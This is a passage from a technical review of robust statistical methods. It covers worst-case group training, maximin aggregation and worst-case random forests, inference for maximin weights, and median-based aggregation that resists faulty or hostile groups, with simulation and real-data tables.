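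In the test on real data, Londschien trained models to predict the logarithm of the amount paid for a New York taxi trip. The training data were 6,033,360 trips from July 2019, grouped by 261 pickup zones, and the test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of the data by zone, while the overall average error stayed about the same. But the results are again only plots, and they compare settings that had similar average errors in the April data, so they show that a better trade-off exists but not that an analyst could have found it using only the July data.

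### Making groups from a single dataset

All the rules so far need groups that differ in informative ways. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) create artificial groups from one dataset by reweighting observations according to the model's own predictions, for instance by keeping only those with predictions below a threshold. If the noise is independent of the causal model's predictions, that model has the same expected squared error at every predicted value, so reweighting doesn't change it. They add a penalty for models whose error varies. The penalty cannot help when the inputs and outcome are jointly normal, because the ordinary least-squares fit then already has the same expected error at every predicted value.

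In a linear simulation, one input causes the outcome and the outcome causes a second input. Least squares uses both inputs and has a squared error of 2.86. Its error rises to between 8.93 and 13.86 under three separate changes to how the outcome affects the second input. The penalized model nearly ignores the second input, and its error is about 4.01 with or without these changes. It therefore has the lower average error if the most harmful change has more than a 10% chance of happening. For the least harmful change, the threshold is 19%.

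Yang and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene in human cells from that of nine others. Their training data combined untreated cells with cells from up to ten experiments, each suppressing a different gene. They tested the models on 50 experiments that suppressed other genes. They included DRIG as well as anchor regression. DRIG is a related method that penalizes the whole increase in squared error relative to the untreated cells, not just the change in the average error. The table gives the largest squared error in any test experiment, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

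| Experiments in training | Pooled fit | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic groups | DRIG with synthetic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Methods that learn from differences between groups gained little from a single experiment, but with five experiments, DRIG overtook the synthetic groups. The pooled fit also improved considerably as the training data became more varied, and with ten experiments its largest error was only 9% above that of anchor regression.

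The design favours the robust methods in two ways. Yang and colleagues selected the 50 test experiments because a least-squares model fitted to untreated cells did worst on them, and they set each method's penalties to the values that worked best in the test. When the training data contained no experiments, in every draw the best penalty for the synthetic groups was the largest they tried, and they do not yet have a rule for choosing this penalty from training data alone.

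## Can separately fitted models be combined when the inputs also shift?

Anchor regression and group DRO each fit one model to all the data. Maximin aggregation takes models already fitted to each group and chooses only one weight for each. If the inputs have the same distribution in every group, this restriction doesn't, in principle, worsen worst-case performance, because the best worst-case model is a convex combination of the group models. But when the inputs also shift, a single jointly trained model can do much better.

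Combining finished models has advantages for privacy and computation, and it is also possible when the data used to fit them are unavailable. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speech recognizer whose many hours of training recordings took up too much disk space to keep. Joint training needs the inputs and outcomes of every group, and the model usually has to be refitted whenever a group is added.

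### Why fixed weights can fail

The game between analyst and adversary shows what goes wrong. Write f_g(x) for the expected outcome of a patient with inputs x in group g, and p_g(x) for how common such patients are there. Suppose the adversary puts the weights w_g on the groups. If the model can take any shape, the analyst's best reply is to predict the average outcome at each x in the resulting mixture:

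f(x) = [sum of w_g·p_g(x)·f_g(x)] / [sum of w_g·p_g(x)].

The best worst-case model also has this form, with the adversary's best weights. If all the groups have the same input distribution, p_g(x) cancels and leaves a convex combination with fixed weights. Otherwise, each group gets more weight at the inputs that are common among its own patients. The formula is the same for squared error, explained variance and regret, but the adversary's best weights generally differ between them.

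Fixed weights can fail even when there is no conditional shift between the groups. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives an example with two possible inputs, a and b. In one group the input is always a and the outcome is always 0, while in the other the input is always b and the outcome is always 1. The first group's model predicts 0 for every input and the second's predicts 1, so each makes no errors on its own group. Any convex combination of the two predicts the same number for a and b, so its mean squared error on an even mixture of the groups is at least 1/4. A model fitted to the pooled data would make no errors. The combination fails because each group's model extrapolates wrongly to the input missing from its data.

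Freni and colleagues construct an example where the relationship between input and outcome also differs across groups. The single input lies between −4 and 4, and is positive for 90% of the observations in groups 1 and 3 but only 10% in group 2. The outcome is the input times a slope, plus noise with variance 1. The slopes are 3, −3 and 2 in groups 1, 2 and 3. The table compares the best fixed-weight combination for squared error with the best worst-case model that may have different slopes for negative and positive inputs. It also includes a pooled fit with two slopes, calculated for groups of equal size.

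| Model | Slope, negative inputs | Slope, positive inputs | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Error in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights | 0 | 0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 22.3 |
| Pooled fit | −2.0 | 2.2 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |
| Best worst case | −2.4 | 2.4 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 12.1 |

The best fixed weights are one half on group 1 and one half on group 2. The two groups' slopes cancel, so the combined model predicts zero for everyone. The best worst-case model uses the same two weights but multiplies them by how common each input is in each group. This gives a slope of 0.9·3 + 0.1·(−3) = 2.4 for positive inputs and −2.4 for negative inputs. The resulting model is V-shaped, although the true relationship in every group is a straight line.

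The pooled fit's worst-case performance is close to the best possible, even though the fit isn't chosen to optimize it. Most of the loss in performance from fixed weights in this example therefore comes from ignoring where each group's observations lie. The maximin effect is also zero here because the slopes have different signs, yet the V-shaped model has an explained variance of at least 10.2 in every group.

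The V-shaped model uses the input as a clue to the group, and that clue can be misleading in a new group. Suppose a new group has the slope of group 1 but inputs spread evenly between −4 and 4. The V-shaped model's squared error on this group is 79.7, compared with 49 for predicting zero. The new group isn't a mixture of the training groups, so the model's guarantee doesn't cover it.

If the analyst has unlabelled inputs from the new group, fixed weights become the right choice again. The method of Wang and colleagues uses the target's inputs for every possible relationship, so p_g(x) is the same throughout and cancels. They point out that group DRO cannot be applied directly here. It would need outcomes that follow each training group's relationship at the target's inputs, and nobody has observed those. The fitted models can predict those outcomes instead.

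### Weights that depend on the input

Fitted models can also be combined with weights that vary from patient to patient. Hoffman and colleagues use the formula above with the fitted group models in place of f_g and estimated densities in place of p_g. They choose the remaining weights, one per group, so that the combined model has nearly the same error in every group. If outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in every group and each model's error on its own group is at most ε, then for any δ > 0 some choice of weights keeps the combined model's error at most ε + δ on every mixture of the groups.

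The test used three collections of digit images: photographs of house numbers and two sets of handwritten digits. Each collection had its own neural network, and 200 labelled images from each collection were enough to learn the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, both on the house numbers alone and averaged over seven test sets made from one, two or all three collections.

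| Model | House numbers | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| Weights that depend on the image | 91.4 | 94.7 |
| One network trained on all the images | 90.9 | 94.6 |

Once the weights could depend on the image, the finished networks performed no worse than joint training. These collections are a favourable case because they look different from one another and an image of a 7 is labelled 7 in all of them. Two hospitals may have similar patients, but a high heart rate may mean something different at each. Weights that depend on the input can then only produce a compromise between the models. In the three-group example, even the best compromise has a worst error of 18.3, while each group's own model has an error of 1 on that group's data.

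Estimating densities is hard when there are many inputs. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues replace the densities with a classifier that estimates the probability that a patient with given inputs came from each group. By Bayes' rule, this carries the same information, and it usually takes less data to learn. In the experiments, the classifier version predicted better than the density version on every task. Its drawback is privacy, because training the classifier in the ordinary way requires pooling inputs from all the hospitals, while each hospital can estimate a density on its own.

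In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) extend the idea to generative models, which assign a probability to every possible text. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of a text's true probability to the model's. For G datasets with no texts in common, they prove that combining the models with any fixed weights leaves a divergence of at least log G from some dataset, even if each dataset's own model is perfect. To get below this bound, they propose weights that depend on the text.

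The log G barrier applies to every generative model because the model's probabilities sum to one, so at least one of the G datasets gets a total probability of 1/G or less. The paper's bound for text-dependent weights is also log G when the target is a single dataset and the models are perfect. A model that predicts outcomes from inputs avoids this problem because it doesn't have to assign the inputs a probability. The paper's theoretical argument that the combination can beat one retrained model is weaker than it looks, since it measures the retrained model against each dataset separately but the combination against the mixture.

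### A random forest for the worst group

Freni and colleagues train one model jointly, but with a method that needs no densities or classifier. A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts a single number in each leaf, normally the average outcome of the training observations there. Their main method changes only these numbers:

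1. Grow ordinary trees on the data from all the groups.
2. Keep each tree's leaves, but choose new leaf values that minimize z, subject to the tree's mean squared error being at most z in every group.
3. Average the trees with equal weights, as usual.

Each group's error is a quadratic function of the leaf values, so Step 2 is a convex programme and standard software can find its global minimum.

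Setting the derivatives to zero shows what the new values are. Let s_g be the share of group g's observations that fall in a particular leaf, and m_g their average outcome there. The new leaf value is

[sum of λ_g·s_g·m_g] / [sum of λ_g·s_g],

where the λ_g are non-negative weights that sum to one. They are the same for all the leaves of a tree, and only groups whose error equals the maximum can have a positive weight. This is the earlier formula again, with the share of a group's observations in the leaf in place of its density. Ordinary trees use the same expression, with λ_g equal to the group's share of all the data.

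If a leaf contains no observations from the groups with positive weight, the programme does not fully determine the leaf's value. The software starts from the ordinary value and tends to stay near it. In the simulations where Freni and colleagues checked for this, it affected fewer than 1% of leaves, and restoring the ordinary values in those leaves made no visible difference.

### Three groups with different slopes

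Their first simulation has 1,000 training observations, divided evenly among three groups. The single input is spread evenly between −4 and 4 in each group. The slopes for negative and positive inputs are (−0.5, 4) in the first group, (3, 0.5) in the second and (2.5, 1) in the third. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each forest has 100 trees with at least 15 observations per leaf. The table gives mean squared errors on new data from the same groups, averaged over 20 repetitions.

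| Method | Largest group error | Pooled error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Leaf values reset after growing | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| Two new leaves set at each split | 18.06 | 14.71 | 7.27 |
| All leaves reset at each split | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
| Ordinary trees, reweighted | 20.90 | 13.50 | 0.70 |
| Best possible worst case | 16.58 | 13.92 | – |

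Resetting the leaf values lowers the largest group error by a third and raises the pooled error by 6%. It achieves nearly all the possible improvement, even though the tree splits don't take the worst group into account. Resetting every leaf at every split takes almost 40 times as long and gains very little. Setting only the two new leaves does worse, because a good value for one leaf depends on the errors in all the others. Reweighting whole trees is less flexible still, and it requires setting aside part of the data to choose the weights. Freni and colleagues therefore use the simple reset, here called the worst-case forest, in the rest of their experiments.

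This simulation shows that the programme works as intended, but it gives no reason to prefer joint training. The inputs have the same distribution in all three groups, and the best worst-case model is the average of the first two groups' models, with slopes of 1.25 and 2.25. Combining separately fitted models with fixed weights could therefore have produced the same model.

### With and without input shift

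Freni and colleagues also run simulations comparing the worst-case forest with magging and group DRO. For magging, they fit a separate forest in each group and choose the weights that minimize the largest squared error. They use squared error instead of explained variance so that all the worst-case methods have the same aim. Group DRO trains a neural network.

There are between two and eight groups, each with 2,000 training observations, five inputs and its own randomly drawn smooth function. The results, from 100 repetitions, appear only as plots:

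- When the inputs have the same distribution in every group, the worst-case forest and magging have similar largest errors, well below those of the ordinary forest and group DRO.
- When each group has its own input distribution, the worst-case forest has the lowest largest error for every number of groups. Magging no longer consistently beats the ordinary forest.
- When five groups are identical, the worst-case forest matches the ordinary forest at every sample size. Magging does worse, because each of its forests learns from only a fifth of the data.

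Group DRO has the largest error in all three settings.

An analyst seldom knows beforehand whether the groups differ, so the comparison with identical groups matters in practice. In that comparison, protection against the worst group reduced the worst-case forest's accuracy very little, if at all. Fitting the models separately reduces accuracy even if the weights are sensible, much as averaging did in the regressions that Dobriban and Sheng studied.

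A smaller example has one input and three groups that differ in both the distribution of that input and the relationship between input and outcome. Freni and colleagues measured the integrated squared difference between each fitted curve and the ideal worst-case curve. The average over 100 runs was 2.25 for the worst-case forest, 4.48 for magging, 6.97 for the ordinary forest and 11.88 for group DRO. So magging's fixed weights can still improve on an ordinary forest when the inputs shift, even though they cannot reach the best solution.

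Leaf size also matters. With one observation per leaf, each tree fits its training data perfectly, and resetting the leaf values changes nothing. Freni and colleagues varied the minimum leaf size from 1 to 40 observations in the setting with input shift. As the leaves got smaller, the advantage of the worst-case forest shrank and the largest errors of both forests fell. The main comparisons used a minimum of 30, so the benefit may be smaller for an analyst who tunes the leaf size of an ordinary forest.

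All of these simulations test the methods on new observations from the training groups. Freni and colleagues justify this with their theorem that no mixture of the groups can have a larger error than the worst group. This is a fair test of whether each method solves the problem it was designed for, but it doesn't show how the methods would perform in a group that is not a mixture of the training groups, like the evenly spread group for which the V-shaped model did so badly.

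### House prices in new counties

Freni and colleagues do use new groups in their test on real data. The California housing data cover 20,640 small areas from the 1990 US census, and the task is to predict the median house value from six inputs, including income, house age and household size. They treat counties as groups and divide the 25 largest into five sets of neighbouring counties. They train on 20 counties and record the largest mean squared error among the other five.

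| Held-out set | Ordinary forest | Worst-case forest | Magging | Group DRO | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.474 | 1.351 | 11.978 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.950 | 0.919 | 0.605 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.754 | 1.005 | 1.226 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.352 | 1.366 | 0.962 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 0.768 | 0.714 |

The worst-case forest is the best method in four of the five sets, and its improvement on the ordinary forest is statistically significant in three of those four. Its error is 23% lower than the ordinary forest's in set III but only 3% to 7% lower in sets I, IV and V, and it is 24% higher in set II. Averaged over the five sets, the largest error falls by about 5%, from 0.770 to 0.733.

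Freni and colleagues suggest that set II is different because its counties are relatively easy to predict. Some counties, such as San Francisco and Marin, are hard to predict whichever county supplies the training data. A forest that concentrates on the hardest training counties should help most when the new counties are hard in a similar way, and it may lose accuracy when they are easy.

They also drew 200 random sets of five test counties. The worst-case forest's largest error was smaller than the ordinary forest's in 126 of them, or 63%. Their binomial test gives a p-value of 0.0001, but it treats the 200 draws as independent even though they all reuse the same 25 counties. The evidence for an advantage in this state is reasonably good, but much weaker than that p-value implies. Their comparison includes no other real dataset.

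The choice of criterion made more difference than the choice between ordinary and worst-case training. Worst-case forests based on explained variance or regret had larger errors than the ordinary forest in every set except II, where their errors were smaller. The version based on explained variance also shrank its predictions towards zero, and its error in set III was 1.683. Magging with its original criterion, explained variance, was worse than the ordinary forest in all five sets. This test measures squared error, which favours the methods that minimize it, but the results still give reason to doubt that regret or explained variance must be safer in practice because they handle unequal noise better in theory.

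### Trees and neural networks

Group DRO did worse than the ordinary forest in all five sets of counties, and it came last in every simulation with random functions. In the simulation with identical groups, worst-case training and pooled training have the same ideal solution, so group DRO's larger error there must come mainly from the neural network or the way it was trained. This may also explain its other poor results, so they don't establish that training a joint model for the worst group works badly unless the model is a forest. Freni and colleagues tried only one implementation, adapted from earlier work.

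Neural networks often do worse than trees on tabular data, whatever objective they are trained on. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular classification datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. It measured accuracy in the worst of four subgroups, defined by attributes such as race and sex. On every dataset, ordinary tree ensembles did about as well as, or better than, neural networks trained with group DRO and other robust methods. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree method XGBoost was significantly more accurate in the worst subgroup than group DRO.

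Gardner and colleagues note that the usual worst-case methods adjust a model in small continuous steps, which standard tree training does not allow. The worst-case forest instead keeps the splits of an ordinary forest and optimizes only the leaf values. Because the two forests have the same splits, comparing them isolates the effect of the worst-case objective. The same comparison for neural networks would need a network trained on the pooled data, and Freni and colleagues did not include one.

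## How far can the estimated weights be trusted?

Magging computes its weights from estimated coefficients, so the weights can be far from the best ones, and a single group whose coefficients are badly estimated or deliberately misreported can determine the result.

### The error bound

Write b̂ for the magging estimate and b* for the maximin effect. Theorem 1 of Bühlmann and Meinshausen states that

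(b̂ − b*)ᵀΣ(b̂ − b*) ≤ 6η₁ + 4η₂κ².

Here η₁ is the largest squared error of any group estimate, measured with Σ as on the left-hand side, η₂ is the largest error in any entry of the estimated covariance matrices, and κ is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute coefficients in any group.

Magging is accurate if every group estimate is accurate. One poor estimate is enough to make the bound useless, and adding groups can never lower η₁, because it is a maximum. With mean aggregation, adding groups tends to reduce the error, because independent errors partly cancel.

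The printed bound on the squared error is too small. Its proof compares the squared length of an estimated combination with that of the true one, but omits the cross term, which is twice the product of the true combination and its error. Suppose two hospitals have true coefficients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their estimates are (1.01, 0.1) and (0.99, −0.1). The inputs are known to be uncorrelated with variance 1. The maximin effect is (1, 0), but magging returns about (0.990, −0.099). Its squared error is 0.0099, while the bound is 0.0006.

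The theorem can be corrected by adding 8M√η₁ to the right-hand side, where M is the length of the longest true coefficient vector, also measured with Σ. This raises the bound in the example to 0.081. The theorem's main conclusion still holds, but the guarantee improves more slowly as the data grow, because halving η₁ halves the printed bound but reduces the new term by only 29%.

Errors in the weights affect predictions less than they affect the coefficients. In this example, the magging estimate still explains a variance of 0.97 in the worse hospital, compared with 1 for the true maximin effect. An analyst who only wants predictions can therefore tolerate errors in the weights that would mislead someone interpreting the coefficients.

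### Twenty hospitals with the same effect

Sampling noise has a much larger effect when the groups are small. Suppose that a single input has a true effect of 1 in each of 20 hospitals, and that each hospital estimates it with a standard error of 0.6. One hospital's estimate is negative with probability 4.8%. The chance that at least one of the 20 is negative is

1 − 0.952²⁰ ≈ 62%.

The maximin estimate is then zero, although all the hospitals share a clear effect. The mean of the same estimates has a standard error of only 0.13.

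More data per hospital helps only slowly. With four times as many patients, the standard error is 0.3 and the chance of a zero falls below 1%, but the smallest of the 20 estimates still averages only 0.44. Raising that average to 0.9 takes about 125 times the original number of patients. The maximin estimate is too small because the rule selects a hospital whose error happens to point towards zero.

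A single small hospital can cause the same problem. If 19 hospitals have standard errors of 0.1 and the small one has a standard error of 1, the small hospital's estimate is negative in 16% of samples.

Merging hospitals reduces the problem. Five groups of four hospitals each would have standard errors of 0.3, and their smallest estimate would average 0.65, compared with 0.44 for 20 groups with the same standard error. But merging also blends hospitals whose true effects differ, just as long time blocks blend coefficients that drift.

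Another remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the overall mean before aggregating, with noisier estimates shrunk more. The standard random-effects formula multiplies an estimate's distance from the mean by τ²/(τ² + v), where τ² is the variance between hospitals and v is the estimate's sampling variance. If τ is 0.2, this factor is only 4% for the small hospital, so an estimate of −0.5 becomes 0.94. Shrinkage would also hide a real reversal at that hospital, but its data are too noisy to establish one.

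### Boundaries and near-identical groups

Guo explains why the uncertainty of maximin weights is hard to measure, using the two-group weight formula given earlier:

w₁ = (Γ₂₂ − Γ₁₂)/(Γ₁₁ + Γ₂₂ − 2Γ₁₂), cut off at 0 and 1.

One difficulty is that cutting off negative weights at zero can bias the combined estimate. For hospitals A and B, with coefficients (1, 3) and (1, 0), the numerator is exactly zero, so the true weight on A lies on the boundary. With small estimation errors, the uncut weight is negative in about half of all samples, and the rule sets it to zero. In the other half, A gets some positive weight, so the errors cannot average out. If all four coefficients have the same small standard error and independent errors, the combined second coefficient is too high by 0.44 standard errors on average. More data shrink this bias and the standard error at the same rate, so the bias never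 becomes negligible relative to the standard error.

The other difficulty comes from the denominator, which is the squared distance between the two groups' coefficients. If the groups are nearly identical, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in Γ can produce almost any weight. For example, the two hospitals in the counterexample to the printed bound have true weights of one half each, but errors of 0.01 in the first coefficients reduce the first hospital's weight to 0.005.

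When two groups have identical true coefficients, any weighted average of those coefficients is correct. But the weights are computed from estimated coefficients, so the rule picks the combination whose errors bring it closest to zero. In one of Guo's simulations with four similar groups, the estimated weight of a group clustered near 0 and 1, and the resulting bias in the combined estimate was about as large as its standard error.

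### Why the usual intervals fail

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It assumes that the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, and both difficulties violate that assumption.

The bootstrap avoids assuming a normal distribution by resampling the data and measuring how much the estimate varies. But the resampled weights scatter around the estimated weight rather than the true one, so the bootstrap can overstate or understate how often the cut-off matters. It also makes the weights look more stable than they are when groups are similar, probably because noise has already pushed the groups' estimates apart and the resamples start from groups that look too distinct.

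Guo explains informally why subsampling, which draws smaller samples without replacement, fails near a boundary. Suppose the true weight is one standard error above zero. The full-data estimate then hits the cut-off in 16% of samples. In subsamples a hundredth of the size, standard errors are ten times as large, so the true weight is only a tenth of a standard error above zero and the estimate hits the cut-off nearly half the time. The subsamples therefore show how the estimator behaves when the true weight is practically at the boundary, but the analyst needs to know how it behaves when the weight is a full standard error away.

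### Intervals from many possible weights

Guo's method separates the uncertainty in the weights from the uncertainty in the group estimates:

1. Estimate Γ, correct it for bias, and estimate how large its remaining errors are likely to be.
2. Draw 500 random versions of Γ around the estimate, with errors of about that size, and discard the most extreme draws.
3. Compute the maximin weights for each remaining draw. Treating those weights as fixed, calculate an ordinary interval for the coefficient of interest.
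4. Report the range covered by all these intervals together.

With enough draws, at least one nearly cancels the actual error in Γ. Its weights are very close to the true weights, and its interval covers the true value about 95% of the time. Nobody can tell which draw this is, so the method keeps them all, which makes the final interval wider than necessary. In large samples, the final interval covers the true value with a probability of at least 94% at the default settings. If it excludes zero, the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the maximin coefficient is zero.

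Guo compared the methods in ten simulated settings with 30 inputs and 1,000 observations per group. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, and the width of Guo's intervals relative to the normal intervals.

| Setting | Normal | Bootstrap | Subsampling | Guo's method | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar groups (six settings) | 69–82% | 54–79% | 38–67% | 96–100% | 1.7–1.8 |
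| Two groups, weight near a boundary (three settings) | 82–90% | 91–96% | 78–93% | 100% | 2.1–5.1 |
| Two clearly different groups (one setting) | 95% | 94% | 84–96% | 100% | 1.7 |

With 500 inputs, the normal intervals covered the truth in only 70% to 85% of samples in the nine difficult settings, even though Guo calculated their standard errors from 500 simulated datasets, which an analyst with one dataset couldn't do. Guo's intervals covered it in 96% to 99% of samples and were 1.5 to 2 times as wide. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% in two of the three boundary settings, so similar groups seem to be the more serious problem for it.

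The theory behind the draws gives weaker guarantees as groups are added, because Γ has G(G + 1)/2 distinct entries and one draw must come close to the truth in all of them. In Guo's bound, halving the best draw's error takes 8 times as many draws for two groups and 32,768 times as many for five. The bound is probably very pessimistic, since 500 draws gave good coverage in simulations with ten groups.

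*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* extends the approach to classification. Its theory also requires the groups to be distinct enough for the amount of data available. If the groups become half as distinct, by the paper's measure, satisfying this condition equally well takes 256 times as much data.

### The earlier confidence regions

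Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already derived confidence regions based on a normal approximation in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*. Their theorem requires unique weights and at least two groups with positive weight. It also rules out any zero-weight group that does exactly as badly as the positive-weight groups. These conditions hold with probability one if the true coefficients come from a continuous distribution, but hospitals A and B violate them. Even when groups satisfy the conditions, they may be so close to violating them that the normal approximation needs a very large sample.

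In simulations where the conditions held, the regions worked well with enough data. With three inputs and three groups, they covered the true maximin effect 92% of the time at 100 observations per group. With 80 inputs and 80 groups, they covered it 38% of the time at 200 observations per group and 92% at 4,000.

When all the groups had identical coefficients, the regions covered the truth 99% to 100% of the time once each group had at least 200 observations. The apparent conflict with Guo's result comes from the different standard errors used in the two studies. Guo measured the estimator's actual spread, while the earlier method calculates the spread from a formula that can give enormous values when the group estimates are close together. Its regions then cover the truth mainly because they are so large. However, with 64 identical groups, 80 inputs and 100 observations per group, coverage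 was 0% because the bias towards zero was so strong.

The paper's appendix suggests a safer alternative. The analyst constructs a confidence region for each group's coefficients, computes the maximin effect for every combination of values in these regions, and keeps all the results. This resembles Guo's method, but doing it directly takes a lot of computation, and the resulting set contains the true maximin effect more often than the stated confidence level.

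### Stabilizing the weights

Guo also proposes changing the target. His ridge version minimizes wᵀΓw + δ·(sum of w_g²), where the added term favours equal weights. For two groups, it adds δ to the numerator of the weight formula and 2δ to the denominator, which keeps the denominator away from zero. In the example with the weight of 0.005, a δ of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.42, close to the correct one half.

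As δ grows, the result approaches mean aggregation. Guo recommends the largest δ up to 2 that keeps the estimated worst explained variance at or above 95% of its unpenalized value. The limit of 2 makes sense only if the outcome is on a standard scale, because Γ is in squared units of the outcome. In a simulation with two nearly identical groups, setting δ to 2 roughly halved the length of his intervals. But these intervals are for a compromise between the maximin effect and the mean, so a significant coefficient no longer means quite the same thing.

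### Yeast in five growth media

Guo applied his intervals to an experiment on 1,008 yeast strains, all descended from a cross between a laboratory strain and a wine strain. The inputs are 4,410 genetic markers, and the outcome is the final size of a colony. The groups are five growth media: ethanol, lactate, lactose, sorbitol and trehalose. The markers explain 51% to 69% of the variance in colony size, depending on the medium.

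He examined ten markers chosen beforehand:

- The marker in KRE33, a gene that yeast needs to live, had the most significant maximin effect.
- Markers in PUF3, CIR2 and WHI2 had effects of nearly the same sign in all the media, but their combined coefficients became significant only with a larger δ.
- Markers in or near BUD3, YOR019W and IRA2 had significant effects in one or two media and opposite or negligible effects in the others. Their maximin effects were not significant.
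- Markers in HSP78, MKT1 and PHM7 had no significant effect in any medium or in the combination.

The pattern agrees with Guo's interpretation of the maximin effect as a summary of stable effects. The evidence for PUF3, CIR2 and WHI2 is weaker than for KRE33, because a larger δ moves the target towards the average effect. The same strains grew in all five media, so unmeasured genetic differences could make the errors correlated across groups. Guo's variance formula treats these errors as independent. The original experiment covered 46 media, and testing the combined model on some of the other 41 would have shown whether stable effects also predict well in new conditions.

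An analyst who only wants to know whether an effect has the same sign in every medium can test it in each one separately and require all the tests to agree. This is more direct than checking for a non-zero maximin coefficient, which can also occur when the effects have different signs.

### Faulty and hostile groups

A hospital may send a wrong estimate because of a software error, a change of units, or an attempt to sabotage the combined model. Computer scientists call a participant that can send anything "Byzantine". Suppose 20 honest hospitals report an effect of 1 for a single input, and a 21st reports something else.

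| Report from hospital 21 | Mean | Maximin | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 48.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| −1000 | −46.7 | 0 | 1 |

Extreme reports can distort the mean, though they are easy to notice. A report of 1000 has no effect on the maximin aggregate, but a report of −0.01 would set it to zero, just as −1000 would. If the honest estimates have standard errors of 0.6, nobody could distinguish a report of −0.01 from ordinary noise.

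With several inputs, one bad group can move the mean to any point. If the 20 honest hospitals have coefficients (1, 0) and one bad hospital reports (−41, 0), the mean becomes (−1, 0), which has an explained variance of −3 in the honest hospitals.

A bad group cannot lengthen the maximin effect, but it can change the effect's direction. In this example, it can move the result to any point in the disc whose diameter runs from the origin to (1, 0). If it reports (0, 1), the result becomes (0.5, 0.5), so an input with no effect in any honest hospital gets half the total weight. Explained variance in the honest hospitals falls from 1 to 0.5.

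The maximin model's explained variance at the honest hospitals cannot fall below zero, even if most of the groups are dishonest. The worst-case guarantee still covers the honest hospitals, and the explained variance it guarantees is the variance of the model's predictions, which is never negative. Dishonest groups can therefore make the model useless but not harmful to the honest hospitals, as long as those hospitals' own estimates are accurate and the analyst computes Γ from a trusted sample of inputs.

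This protection applies only to explained variance, because under raw squared error a very noisy group can receive all the weight. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) warns that worst-case training may fail when the mix of groups changes and the training data also contain outliers.

### Medians instead of means

Median-type rules protect against extreme reports in either direction. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes several for hospitals that train a model together:

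- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coefficient separately.
- The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values of each coefficient and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors.

A rule's breakdown point is the share of bad reports needed to move its result arbitrarily far. A single bad report can do this to the mean. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of combining scores from several language models, explains that the geometric median has a breakdown point of about one half. With three sources, one bad report cannot move it arbitrarily far, but two can. If the analyst weights hospitals by size, the limit depends on the bad hospitals' share of the total weight rather than their number. According to *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026), a weighted median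 stays bounded while the corrupted items hold less than half of the total weight. A hospital with more than half the patients could therefore determine the result alone.

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) compared the median with the mean in robot control, where a system combines several predictions of the robot's next action. It examined 53,704 time steps in which some predictions were corrupted, but few enough for the median's guarantee to apply. The median always stayed within the range of the clean predictions, while the mean fell outside it in 81% to 93% of these steps. However, the breakdown point did not predict how much the robot's performance improved.

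The median also works well with ordinary sampling noise. In the example of 20 hospitals with standard errors of 0.6, the median has a standard error of about 0.17, only slightly worse than the mean's 0.13. It is far better than the maximin estimate, which is usually zero.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Variational Bayes by Min-Max Median Aggregation*, apply the idea to whole probability distributions that describe the uncertainty about a model's parameters. They split one dataset into m subsets of n observations and replace an average over the subsets with a form of median. The method tolerates corruption of any fixed share of subsets below one half, whereas one bad subset can move the averaged version arbitrarily far. If a share α of the subsets is corrupt, the error is of order

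α/√n + 1/√(mn) + 1/n^(3/4).

In an earlier result, the error term for corruption was √(α/n). With 5% of the subsets corrupted, the new term is about 4.5 times smaller. But these subsets come from a single population, so any large disagreement between them is a sign of a fault.

### When honest groups disagree

Real hospitals also disagree because their patients and practices differ. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves a bound that shows how this weakens the geometric median. With n groups, B of them bad, its distance from the honest groups' mean is at most

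2·(1 + B/(n − 2B))

times the honest groups' average distance from that mean. For 21 groups, the factor is 2.1 with one bad group and 22 with ten. If the honest groups agree exactly, the geometric median is exactly right in both cases. If they differ, the bound stays above zero however many patients each hospital has.

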